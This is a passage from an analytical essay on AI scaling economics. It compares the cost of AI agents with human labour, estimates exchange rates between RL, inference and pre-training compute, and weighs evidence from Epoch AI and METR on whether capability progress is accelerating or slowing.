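Ord's hourly cost already accounts for task length. Dividing it by the human wage gives the share of human cost that Greenblatt recommends using, which is shown in the last column of the table of Ord's estimates. So they disagree more about the facts than about the measure. Ord's evidence suggests that this share has been rising in models' best results. Greenblatt's view could still be right if each new model can also do longer tasks at a low share, such as 5%. To settle this, METR or someone else would have to publish cost curves for many successive models and compare their horizons at the same share of human cost.

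One of the measures METR (2026) proposed in a July note on measuring ability is an agent's overall value to a hypothetical user who chooses how much to spend on it. A higher score does not increase this value if the user would not pay for it.

The proportional stretch may also be shorter in ordinary work than on benchmarks. A benchmark task usually has clear instructions and a definite test of success. In real software projects, engineers spend much of their time working out what the task is, using their knowledge of the product and its users. An agent without that knowledge may explore many wrong approaches, and the number of wrong approaches can grow faster than the length of the task.

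Failures raise the cost further, because a user may have to pay for several attempts. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, and has a 50% chance of finishing one as long as its time horizon h. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), so the user needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average:

AI cost per success / human cost = share for one attempt × 2^(t/h)

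If one attempt costs 1% as much as a person, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to about 6.6 times its horizon. For a task ten times its horizon, it costs ten times as much as the person. A tenfold fall in the price of inference raises the break-even point only to 10 horizons. In this model, better reliability does far more than lower prices to make long tasks affordable.

The result depends on how the chance of success is assumed to fall with task length. If it were 1/(1 + t/h), which is also 50% at the horizon, the break-even point would be 99 horizons, and a tenfold price cut would move it to 999. The two formulas differ most on very long tasks, where agents almost always fail and there is little data to choose between them. Both calculations assume the user can recognize a successful attempt at no cost.

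### How long a new capability stays expensive

Ord concluded that relying on longer reasoning would create a lasting financial burden, because users pay for inference on every task. Epoch AI agreed in February 2026 that the burden is real, but replied that it may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. If an AI could first build a complex web interface for $50,000, a tenfold annual fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord's analysis could not show such a fall because it included only models that were at the frontier when released.

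The waiting time follows from the size of the gap:

years until affordable = log(starting cost / affordable cost) / log(annual fall)

By Ord's figures, o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon. If a company would use an agent only at a tenth of the human cost, or $12 an hour, the price would have to fall about 29-fold. That would take 25 months if prices fell fivefold a year, or 18 months if they fell tenfold a year.

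Ord and Epoch AI could both be right. Suppose the hourly cost of each new record doubles every year and, once a record is set, the cost of matching it falls fivefold a year. Each capability would eventually become affordable, but the wait would get about five months longer with every year of progress. The longest affordable task would advance at about 70% of the speed of the longest possible task. The affordable task length would still grow quickly, but it would fall further behind the record, as Ord predicts.

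The fivefold or tenfold fall may not apply to long agent tasks, since most of the evidence comes from short questions. Epoch AI points out that distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. A model below some minimum size probably can't be a good general agent, however well a developer trains it.

A chip shortage could slow the fall in prices or temporarily reverse it. In an analysis of what it takes to serve the open model Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI warned that demand may soon exceed supply, particularly for agents that keep a lot of text in their context. If that happens, it expects access to frontier capabilities to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models that will soon match today's frontier.

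## How much of one kind of compute replaces another?

A developer who wants better results can use more pre-training, more RL or more reasoning tokens per task. To choose between them, the developer needs to know their exchange rate, meaning how much one must increase to bring the same improvement as a given increase in another. If each input has a log-linear effect on the score, this rate depends only on the slopes. For example, if tenfold more RL compute adds r points and tenfold more inference compute adds i points, then multiplying RL compute by x adds as much as multiplying inference compute by x^(r/i).

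### The rate between RL and inference

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025, revised November), Ord compares the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or about 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

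Ord rounds the ratio of the slopes to one half. At that ratio, using 10 times as much RL compute has the same effect as using √10 (about 3.2) times as many tokens. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes 10,000 times as much RL compute.

Rounding matters over such long ranges. With a slope of exactly 16.5 points, the climb from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much RL compute. Ord also uses a longer curve from the launch of o3, covering three orders of magnitude of o1's training and one more of o3's. On that curve, the score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the same climb would take about 7,400 times as much. All three figures support the claim that RL needs roughly twice as many orders of magnitude as inference.

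Finished models provide another check. OpenAI's charts suggest that o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, so o3 should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and it does on AIME. This is better evidence than the training curves alone because it compares the two models at different token counts.

Ord's last check is weaker. On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. This is consistent with GPT-5 having had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI hasn't said how much RL GPT-5 had. A smaller increase in RL combined with better training methods could explain the difference equally well.

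### How far to trust it

All the RL training curves come from one company and from versions of one exam. The slope for inference has broader support, since Ord finds about the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a mock AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1. He argues that other companies can't be scaling RL much better than OpenAI, because their models are about as good as OpenAI's. But similar scores could come from very different amounts of compute, and outsiders don't know how much each company used.

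The original charts have no numbers for compute, but OpenAI later published a version with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirms that both charts cover a factor of 100. The absolute amounts are still missing. They don't affect the ratio of the slopes, but without them nobody outside OpenAI can work out what a tenfold increase cost.

A bigger problem is that o3 may have had better training tasks and a better algorithm than o1, not just more RL compute. Some of the threefold saving in tokens may have come from those improvements rather than from RL compute, so the true rate could be worse for RL than Ord's. If Kourabi and Patel are right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share a base model, the base model didn't cause the saving.

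Some of the 16.5 points attributed to RL on the training curve may also have come from extra reasoning tokens. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer answers as its training went on, and o1 may have done the same. The comparison of o1 with o3 avoids this problem because it measures the gap between the models at the same score.

Finally, the rate at which inference compute replaces RL compute can't stay fixed as scores near a ceiling. Past the middle of the curve, further RL would probably raise the score on the same test less. Once adding tokens stops helping, no amount of inference compute can replace RL.

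### Does RL raise the limit on what tokens can do?

This last point was the main objection from readers of Ord's essay. One commenter argued that developers use RL to raise the level at which the inference curve flattens out, not to get results they could already get by using more inference compute. Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000 times as much RL as the version that had only been pre-trained. The commenter asked whether that earlier version would match Grok 4 if it could use 100 times as much inference compute, as Ord's exchange rate implies.

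Ord answered that most of RL's benefit comes from making longer chains of thought useful. A developer who wants that gain has to pay for RL during training and then for the longer chains on every task, so more RL doesn't avoid rising inference costs.

RL compute and inference compute can replace each other only over the range where both still raise the score. Outside that range they complement each other, and a model without RL may be unable to use as many tokens as the exchange rate implies it needs. The threefold figure is a reasonable guide for comparing two reasoning models like o1 and o3, but not for comparing a reasoning model with its base model.

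The commenter also expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to help at least as much as the last, mostly by making longer reasoning useful. Ord replied that he wasn't predicting an end to RL, and conceded that one sentence about its limits sounded stronger than he meant. In his October version, Ord wrote that developers may already have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. In November he wrote that they may be losing it, and allowed for a further 10- or 100-fold increase in RL, where he had earlier mentioned only a tenfold increase.

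### From inference to pre-training

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. To estimate how much RL would bring a similar improvement, Ord combines two exchange rates. He cites Andy Jones's 2021 work on board games and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. Both suggest that a hundredfold increase in training is worth roughly a thousandfold increase in inference. Ord's own rate turns that thousandfold increase, which is three orders of magnitude, into six orders of RL:

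100 times the pre-training ≈ 1,000 times the inference ≈ 1,000,000 times the RL

He considers an increase of this size impossible for the foreseeable future. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. A million times as much compute would mean replacing each of those chips with five data centres of 200,000 chips each, and using five years of the world's electricity.

More recently, Ruiloba Portilla studied the trade-off between training and inference as a fellow at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He grouped models by their estimated training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much needed 111,300. He concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference.

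The ratio of Ord's token counts is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, rather than 1.4 orders, which would be a ratio of 25. Both values are within Epoch AI's range of one to two orders. The table shows how much the choice of value affects Ord's result, assuming that RL needs twice as many orders as inference.

| Inference needed to replace tenfold more training | RL needed to match 100 times the pre-training |
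|---|---|
| 10 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 10,000 times |
| 14 times (Ruiloba Portilla's token counts) | about 40,000 times |
| 25 times (Ruiloba Portilla's stated estimate) | about 400,000 times |
| 32 times (Ord's assumption) | 1,000,000 times |
| 100 times (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 100,000,000 times |

The figure of one million is therefore the middle of a range spanning four orders of magnitude. Even the low end would be extremely expensive for a company that already spends as much on RL as on pre-training.

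Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because smaller models use less compute per token. If developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters. The less-trained model would then use 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as much inference compute, so inference would be a much better substitute for training when measured in compute than in tokens.

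How well inference compute substitutes for training compute varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla found that, on a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed ten times as many tokens to match those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. He also compared the two gpt-oss models, the larger of which had about nine times as much training compute. That comparison suggests that inference compute replaces training compute less well on harder tests.

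Substitution also has limits in both directions. On a plot of training compute against inference compute, the combinations that reach a given score form a rough L. Near the bend, a developer can trade one for the other, but along either arm, more of one no longer makes up for less of the other.

These limits matter for MIRI's proposal to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ord had worried that enough inference could make a model trained at that threshold as capable as one trained with 10²⁷. If replacing each order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, this would require about 16,000 times as many tokens, and Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off well before that. But his estimate of the rate depends on one score on one benchmark, and the training compute of most closed models is also an estimate.

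### Why RL's slope is shallow

Ord suggested that RL scales badly because a pass-or-fail reward carries so little information. A commenter pointed out that this alone doesn't explain why RL's curve has a shallower slope than pre-training's. If RL always learned 1/10,000 as much per FLOP as pre-training, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart but have the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if RL's disadvantage grew during training.

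Longer attempts could have this effect. Ord noted that the length of R1-Zero's answers rose roughly linearly, from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over about 8,000 training steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope of the score against the logarithm of compute is then half what it would be if every step used the same compute.

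If Ord's tentative calculation is right, some of the poor scaling comes from how developers run RL, and they could reduce the problem by controlling the length of attempts. The commenter thought that more varied training tasks would also help, because companies had increased RL compute much faster than the supply of tasks. He guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, rather than a million times as much.

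Algorithms and chips also keep improving. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* uses estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4, for a combined factor of 4.2. That is a tenfold increase every 1.6 years, so a millionfold increase would take just under ten years with no growth in spending. However, this assumes that the algorithmic gains apply fully to RL, which the estimates don't establish.

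### When does more RL pay?

Scaling up RL added little to the total cost of training at first because RL started small. In Ord's example, the step from o1 to o3 raised RL from 1% of the cost of pre-training to 10%, so the total cost of training rose from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, an increase of 9%. Getting the same improvement from inference would have tripled the cost of every task. But if RL already costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training.

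Whether that is still worthwhile depends on how much people will use the model. Let R be the current cost of RL and I the expected spending on inference over the model's lifetime. Tenfold more RL costs an extra 9R. The same improvement from 3.16 times as many tokens costs an extra 2.16I. More RL is the cheaper choice when

9R < 2.16I, or R < 0.24I.

The cost of pre-training doesn't appear, because the developer pays it either way. In this table, pre-training costs 100 units.

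| RL cost before the increase | Total training cost, before and after | Extra cost of RL | Lifetime inference spending needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 → 110 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 110 → 200 | 90 | 42 |
| 100 | 200 → 1,100 | 900 | 417 |

In the last row, a tenfold increase in RL saves money overall if the developer expects to spend more than about twice the original training budget on inference. Spending that much is plausible for a popular model. Ord says that frontier companies already spend more on running their models than on training them. So a 5.5-fold rise in training cost doesn't by itself show that RL is no longer worthwhile.

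The calculation assumes that the threefold exchange rate holds beyond the range Ord measured. It also assumes that the developer has enough good tasks for the larger run, that more tokens would still raise the score, and that RL doesn't change the length of the model's answers. It treats the number of tasks as fixed and the cost of a task as proportional to its tokens.

Some of these assumptions overstate the case for RL. RL often lengthens answers, and a developer who replaces a model after six months has less time to recover the cost. Falling inference prices also reduce I. But tripling the tokens makes users wait longer, a disadvantage that the calculation ignores.

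A developer doesn't have to choose between ten times the RL and three times the tokens, and a mixture is usually cheaper. Under Ord's rate, a given score requires a fixed value of √R × I. The total cost R + I is lowest when RL costs half as much as inference. For example, these three plans reach the same score:

| RL | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 316 | 340 |
| 84 | 169 | 253 |
| 240 | 100 | 340 |

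Ord's log-linear slopes imply that spending on RL should grow faster than spending on inference until it is half as large, as it did in the first years of reasoning models. Both should then grow by the same factor, which would keep RL's share at one third. In the discussion of his essay, however, Ord suggested that the best plan would increase inference by twice as many orders of magnitude as RL, for example 10,000-fold against 100-fold, so that RL's share of compute would keep shrinking. The best amount of RL also rises as a model gains users, because a one-off improvement benefits more tasks.

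Ord and his critics also disagreed about who would pay for more inference. Many people pay about $1 a day for a chatbot, and Ord thinks most of them couldn't pay more than about $10 a day in the near future. At today's prices, using a thousand times as much inference per query would raise the cost from $1 to $1,000 a day. One critic replied that RL lets models do longer and more valuable jobs, for which customers will pay more. Ord agreed that this might happen in some industrial uses, such as coding, but remained sceptical.

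### Pre-training makes RL work better

The returns from RL depend on the base model, but exchange rates treat pre-training and RL as separate ways to raise a score. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence using language models that play chess and are small enough to train many times. With chess, they could also control all the training data and check every move.

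They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and used RL on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was right. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, pass@1 followed the law

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C₀).

L is the loss after pre-training, N the number of parameters and T the number of pre-training tokens. C is the RL compute, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the score when C equals C₀, and g gives the points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. The law is log-linear because most runs stopped too early to show a ceiling.

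Pre-training affects both the height and the slope of the RL curve. Models with lower pre-training loss score higher at the same RL compute, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the reference amount of RL compute. More pre-training tokens also make the curve steeper, with a correlation of 0.84. Model size affects the slope less than the number of tokens does.

No single exchange rate between pre-training and RL fits this pattern. In an invented example, one model scores 30% at the reference amount of RL and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while a model pre-trained for longer scores 40% and gains 8. The weaker model needs 100 times the reference amount to reach 40%. If the stronger model also gets 100 times the reference amount, it reaches 56%, and the weaker model needs about 160,000 times the reference amount to match it.

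Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and RL. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pre-training, because RL achieves little with a weak base model. As the budget grows, further pre-training helps less, and the best share for RL rises. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32% of total compute. An extrapolation from the fitted law gave a gentler rise, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

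The best split between pre-training and RL depends on how success is measured. RL clearly improved pass@1, but it barely changed pass@16 except in the smallest model, and more pre-training was often the better way to raise pass@16. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also strengthened wrong ones. A developer who plans to sample many attempts and can check them well should therefore put more of the budget into pre-training.

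Shen and colleagues found the same general pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model, pre-trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and then trained with RL on maths problems. Versions with more pre-training scored higher after RL and improved faster. They warn against applying the chess percentages to language models, since chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and no knowledge of the world. The percentages are also shares of FLOP, and because RL uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, its share of the cost would be higher.

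### Training a model for many attempts

How a developer should use its pre-training compute depends on how many attempts it plans to run on each task. A common rule, named after DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This gives roughly the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

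Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included that cost. They looked for the model size N, number of training tokens D and number of attempts k that give the best result within two budgets:

training: 6ND ≤ C_train

inference: 2Nk ≤ C_inf

Halving a model's size lets a developer train it on twice as many tokens and run twice as many attempts with the same compute. Each attempt is usually weaker than one by the larger model, so the smaller model does better only if the extra attempts more than make up for that weakness.

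In their experiments they did, by a wide margin. The table compares the best models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, when both had the same two budgets. The budgets determine the number of training tokens and attempts.

| | Small model, trained for longer | Model following the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 37 million | 455 million |
| Training tokens per parameter | about 3,100 | about 21 |
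| Attempts per question | about 27 | about 2 |
| Pass@k | 49.9% | 27.3% |

The small models scored higher than the Chinchilla-style models on all eight tasks, although both scored below 2% on some. They also scored higher after fine-tuning on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues tested this. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an 84-million-parameter model reached 66.8% and the best Chinchilla-style model 57.6%. Fine-tuning somewhat reduced the recommended amount of extra training, which fits earlier evidence that models given extra training are harder to fine-tune.

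This doesn't contradict Ruiloba Portilla's finding that models with more training compute do better at any token budget, because Roberts and colleagues compared models with equal training compute, so their small models were trained on far more text. All their models also had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tasks had short answers. A long proof or software project may still need a capable model on every attempt.

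Roberts and colleagues also measured success by pass@k, which assumes a checker that can always pick out a correct attempt. With an imperfect checker, a larger, more reliable model becomes more attractive. Their experiments didn't include RL. In the chess study, which included RL but scored single attempts, the best amount of pre-training data stayed close to the Chinchilla rule.

Small models trained for a long time are also a cheap way to generate large amounts of new training data. A developer can generate many long attempts once, keep the best ones and train the next model to produce similar answers with less reasoning. The inference compute becomes part of the training cost, and users get the improvement without paying for the extra tokens each time.

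Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this are in place. Models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the Chinchilla rule, and the cost of running them has fallen sharply. But he finds no direct evidence of how much developers gain from repeating the cycle. If the gains are large, Ord's exchange rate overstates how much inference compute is needed in the long run, because some of what a model first achieves through long reasoning would later come from training.

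## How much recent progress do these axes explain, and can it continue?

Models can go from near zero to near 100% on a benchmark within a year or two, so no single benchmark can track several years of progress. Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

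### A faster rise since 2024

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record score from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the rate rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date, so the acceleration is better established than its timing.

In a newer analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It found that the record score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The record among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

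The newest record on the reasoning line dates from June 2026, so later models can be used to test its predictions. The line predicts a score of 165.3 for early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166, so the index was still on trend then. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about six points above the line and at the upper edge of its 90% prediction interval.

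Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point" in *The Epoch Brief*. By then, Epoch AI had also changed how it calculates the index, which moved scores by about one point on average, and its estimate for Astra had risen to 169. The gap between Fable 5.2 and the older line is therefore a little uncertain.

### How much credit do reasoning models deserve?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, fitting each curve to earlier models and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual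 measures.

Pairs of closely related models give a more direct comparison. These are their scores in Epoch AI's data:

| Models | Conventional version | Reasoning version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 versions | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 |

Turning a conventional model into a reasoning model thus adds about six points. The record rose by 36 points between June 2024 and September 2026, so this step explains about a sixth of the rise. The rest must have other causes, which may include later improvements to reasoning models.

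Judging by OpenAI's models, much of the recent progress seems to have come from later reasoning training, at least until mid-2025. GPT-4o held the record in May 2024 with 129 points, and GPT-5 held it in August 2025 with 150. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built both on the same base model, the whole 21-point rise came from work after pre-training. That work includes better training tasks, data and tools, as well as more RL compute and longer reasoning.

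The timing is evidence that reasoning models don't explain all of the acceleration. The interval for the date of the bend ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before o1-preview came out. Progress in non-reasoning models also sped up. Their record score rose by 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by almost nine points in the nine and a half months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. The first figure is rough, because GPT-4's score could be off by about five points. Some of the later models may also have been trained on the output of reasoning models, which would make it harder to separate the progress of the two groups.

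Epoch AI adds to this problem by counting every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Its reasoning trend since February 2025 therefore includes progress from any cause, and new base models, better data and better tools all contribute to the 14 points a year. Even in 2024, developers increased inference compute, used more RL and introduced reasoning tokens within a few months of each other, so the index can't separate their effects.

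### The case for a slowdown

RL compute can't keep growing faster than total training compute, whose growth Epoch AI put at about fourfold a year in 2025. Chip supply is growing more slowly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. To expand RL faster than chip supply grows, a developer has to take chips from its other work or from its competitors.

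Longer reasoning can still raise scores, but users pay for it on every task. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks, with a score of 65. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that it wrote 275 million tokens across the index's nine tests, almost four times the median for competing models. The average task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 53 and cost $7.63 per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The ECI doesn't measure cost, so it can stay on trend even if each record-setting model costs much more to use than the last.

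The gains may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and maths, where programs can check the answers and developers have concentrated their RL. The analysis found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a change.

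In a February 2026 forecast that combined several of these points, Toby Ord expected perhaps "a bit of slowdown" that year and "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He expected scaling as a whole to become a substantially smaller source of progress, maybe half as important as before. He also thought that benchmarks had become less representative of other abilities since reasoning models arrived, because RL improves only some skills.

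Ord's forecast still left room for growth. He thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and then tenfold again, because GPT-4.5 had shown that companies could afford a training run of that size. At the old pace of tenfold every four months, this hundredfold increase would have taken eight months, until about October 2026. At fourfold a year, it would take more than three years. Ord also expected new chips and better engineering to help, and thought METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because developers spent more on inference. An index still on trend in September 2026 is therefore consistent with his forecast.

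### The case for continued growth

Pre-training has continued too. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits large investments in both pre-training and RL. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI also published figures in November 2026 showing that its base models' perplexity has improved over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, more pre-training made RL more productive, so a new base model can increase the gains from RL compute.

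Inference is also getting cheaper, which offsets some of the cost of longer reasoning. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task. At maximum effort, Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used fewer tokens. But its higher price per token made each task about 60% more expensive, so OpenAI's customers pay more for the best score available to them.

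Tillman thinks further gains could come from compute extrapolation, where a model keeps improving with more compute than its training tasks used. He believes it probably speeds up the most impressive advances and could have a larger effect than ordinary inference scaling. He also expects better context management and groups of agents to extend it. If he is right, a developer could get more from longer reasoning without paying for equally long training tasks. Public evidence for this is still limited.

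AI systems may also speed up the research that produces their successors. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so this speedup would come on top of the acceleration in 2024.

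Much of the estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

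The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check the result properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

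The result also depends partly on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in speed. Epoch AI's public data up to June 2026 are similarly inconclusive. The record rose from 150.3 to 162.5 in the eight months after October 2025, or about 18 points a year. But the October model was two points below the trend, and measuring from the trend line instead gives a rate of 15 points a year, hardly faster than before.

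People who follow the subject closely read the report differently. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". A few days later, Anthropic decided that its newest model had not crossed the company's own threshold for accelerating AI research. thezvi disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

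METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

### A projection from the o1 chart

The slope of o1's training curve shows how much a change in the growth of RL compute could matter. On Ord's reading, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about 16.5 percentage points on AIME. The yearly gain is then

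points per year = 16.5 × log₁₀(annual growth factor).

| Growth of RL compute | Annual factor | AIME points per year | Years to gain 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every four months | 1,000 | 50 | 1 |
| Fourfold a year | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 7 | 7.6 |

The last row shows the yearly gain if RL compute grows only as fast as the world's additions of computing capacity. A slowdown is expected because the yearly gain falls by four-fifths from the first row to the second, even though RL compute still quadruples every year.

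Cheaper inference could make up some of the difference. On the other o1 chart, ten times as much inference compute added 30 points. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that chips alone make inference 1.4 times cheaper each year, which would give a user with a fixed budget about four more points a year. If the cost of a given result falls fivefold and the user spends all the savings on more reasoning, the gain would be about 21 points. The 21-point figure is too high to add to the table, because part of the fivefold fall comes from better training, which may include the RL gains already counted.

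None of this is a forecast of general capability. A score that starts at 33% and rises 50 points a year would pass 100% after 16 months, so its growth has to slow before then.

The formula behind Epoch AI's maths index shows how a test's upper limit hides progress. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. If a is 1, raising θ from b to b + 1 increases the chance from 50% to 73%. Raising it from b + 3 to b + 4 increases it only from 95% to 98%. The same improvement in ability adds 23 points in one case and three in the other.

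Researchers respond by introducing harder tests, each with its own slope. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, so neither test leaves much room to measure improvement in later models. Scores on a replacement test might start near zero and hardly move for a year, or rise by 50 points in a few months. The o1 slope isn't enough to predict which will happen, because it comes from one exam in a subject that developers train on heavily.

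The ECI isn't capped at 100, so it gives a better idea of how much RL compute contributes. OpenAI's chart showed o3 with ten times the training compute of o1, and o3's index score is 4.4 points higher. At that rate, quadrupling RL compute each year would add 2.6 points a year, far less than the actual rise of 14. The record rose by 19 points between o3 and Astra. Fourfold annual growth would explain about four of those points, and even a hundredfold increase over the whole period would explain about nine.

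This calculation is rough, since the scores of o1 and o3 could each be off by a point or two, and a better base model may gain more from the same increase in RL. Still, it suggests that RL compute alone didn't cause the rise after o3. If so, slower growth in RL compute would reduce overall progress by much less than the AIME table implies, as long as the other sources of progress continue.

### What would settle the disagreement?

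Both sides accept that benchmark scores have risen quickly, but they disagree partly about how much the gains carry over to work that no program can check. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. One round of tests shows how well the models do this work but not how fast they are improving. If their results on such tasks improve steadily as the ECI rises, the gains carry over well, but if the ECI rises another 14 points and the work is hardly better, Ord's concern about narrow progress is justified.

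They also disagree about whether prices will keep falling fast enough to make expensive reasoning affordable. If the cost of a given result falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, some model should match Fable 5.2's 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index for about $2 to $5 per task by November 2027. A price still near $20 would suggest that high inference costs last longer than Epoch AI expects. This test would have to use the same version of the index, and long agent tasks would need a separate test.

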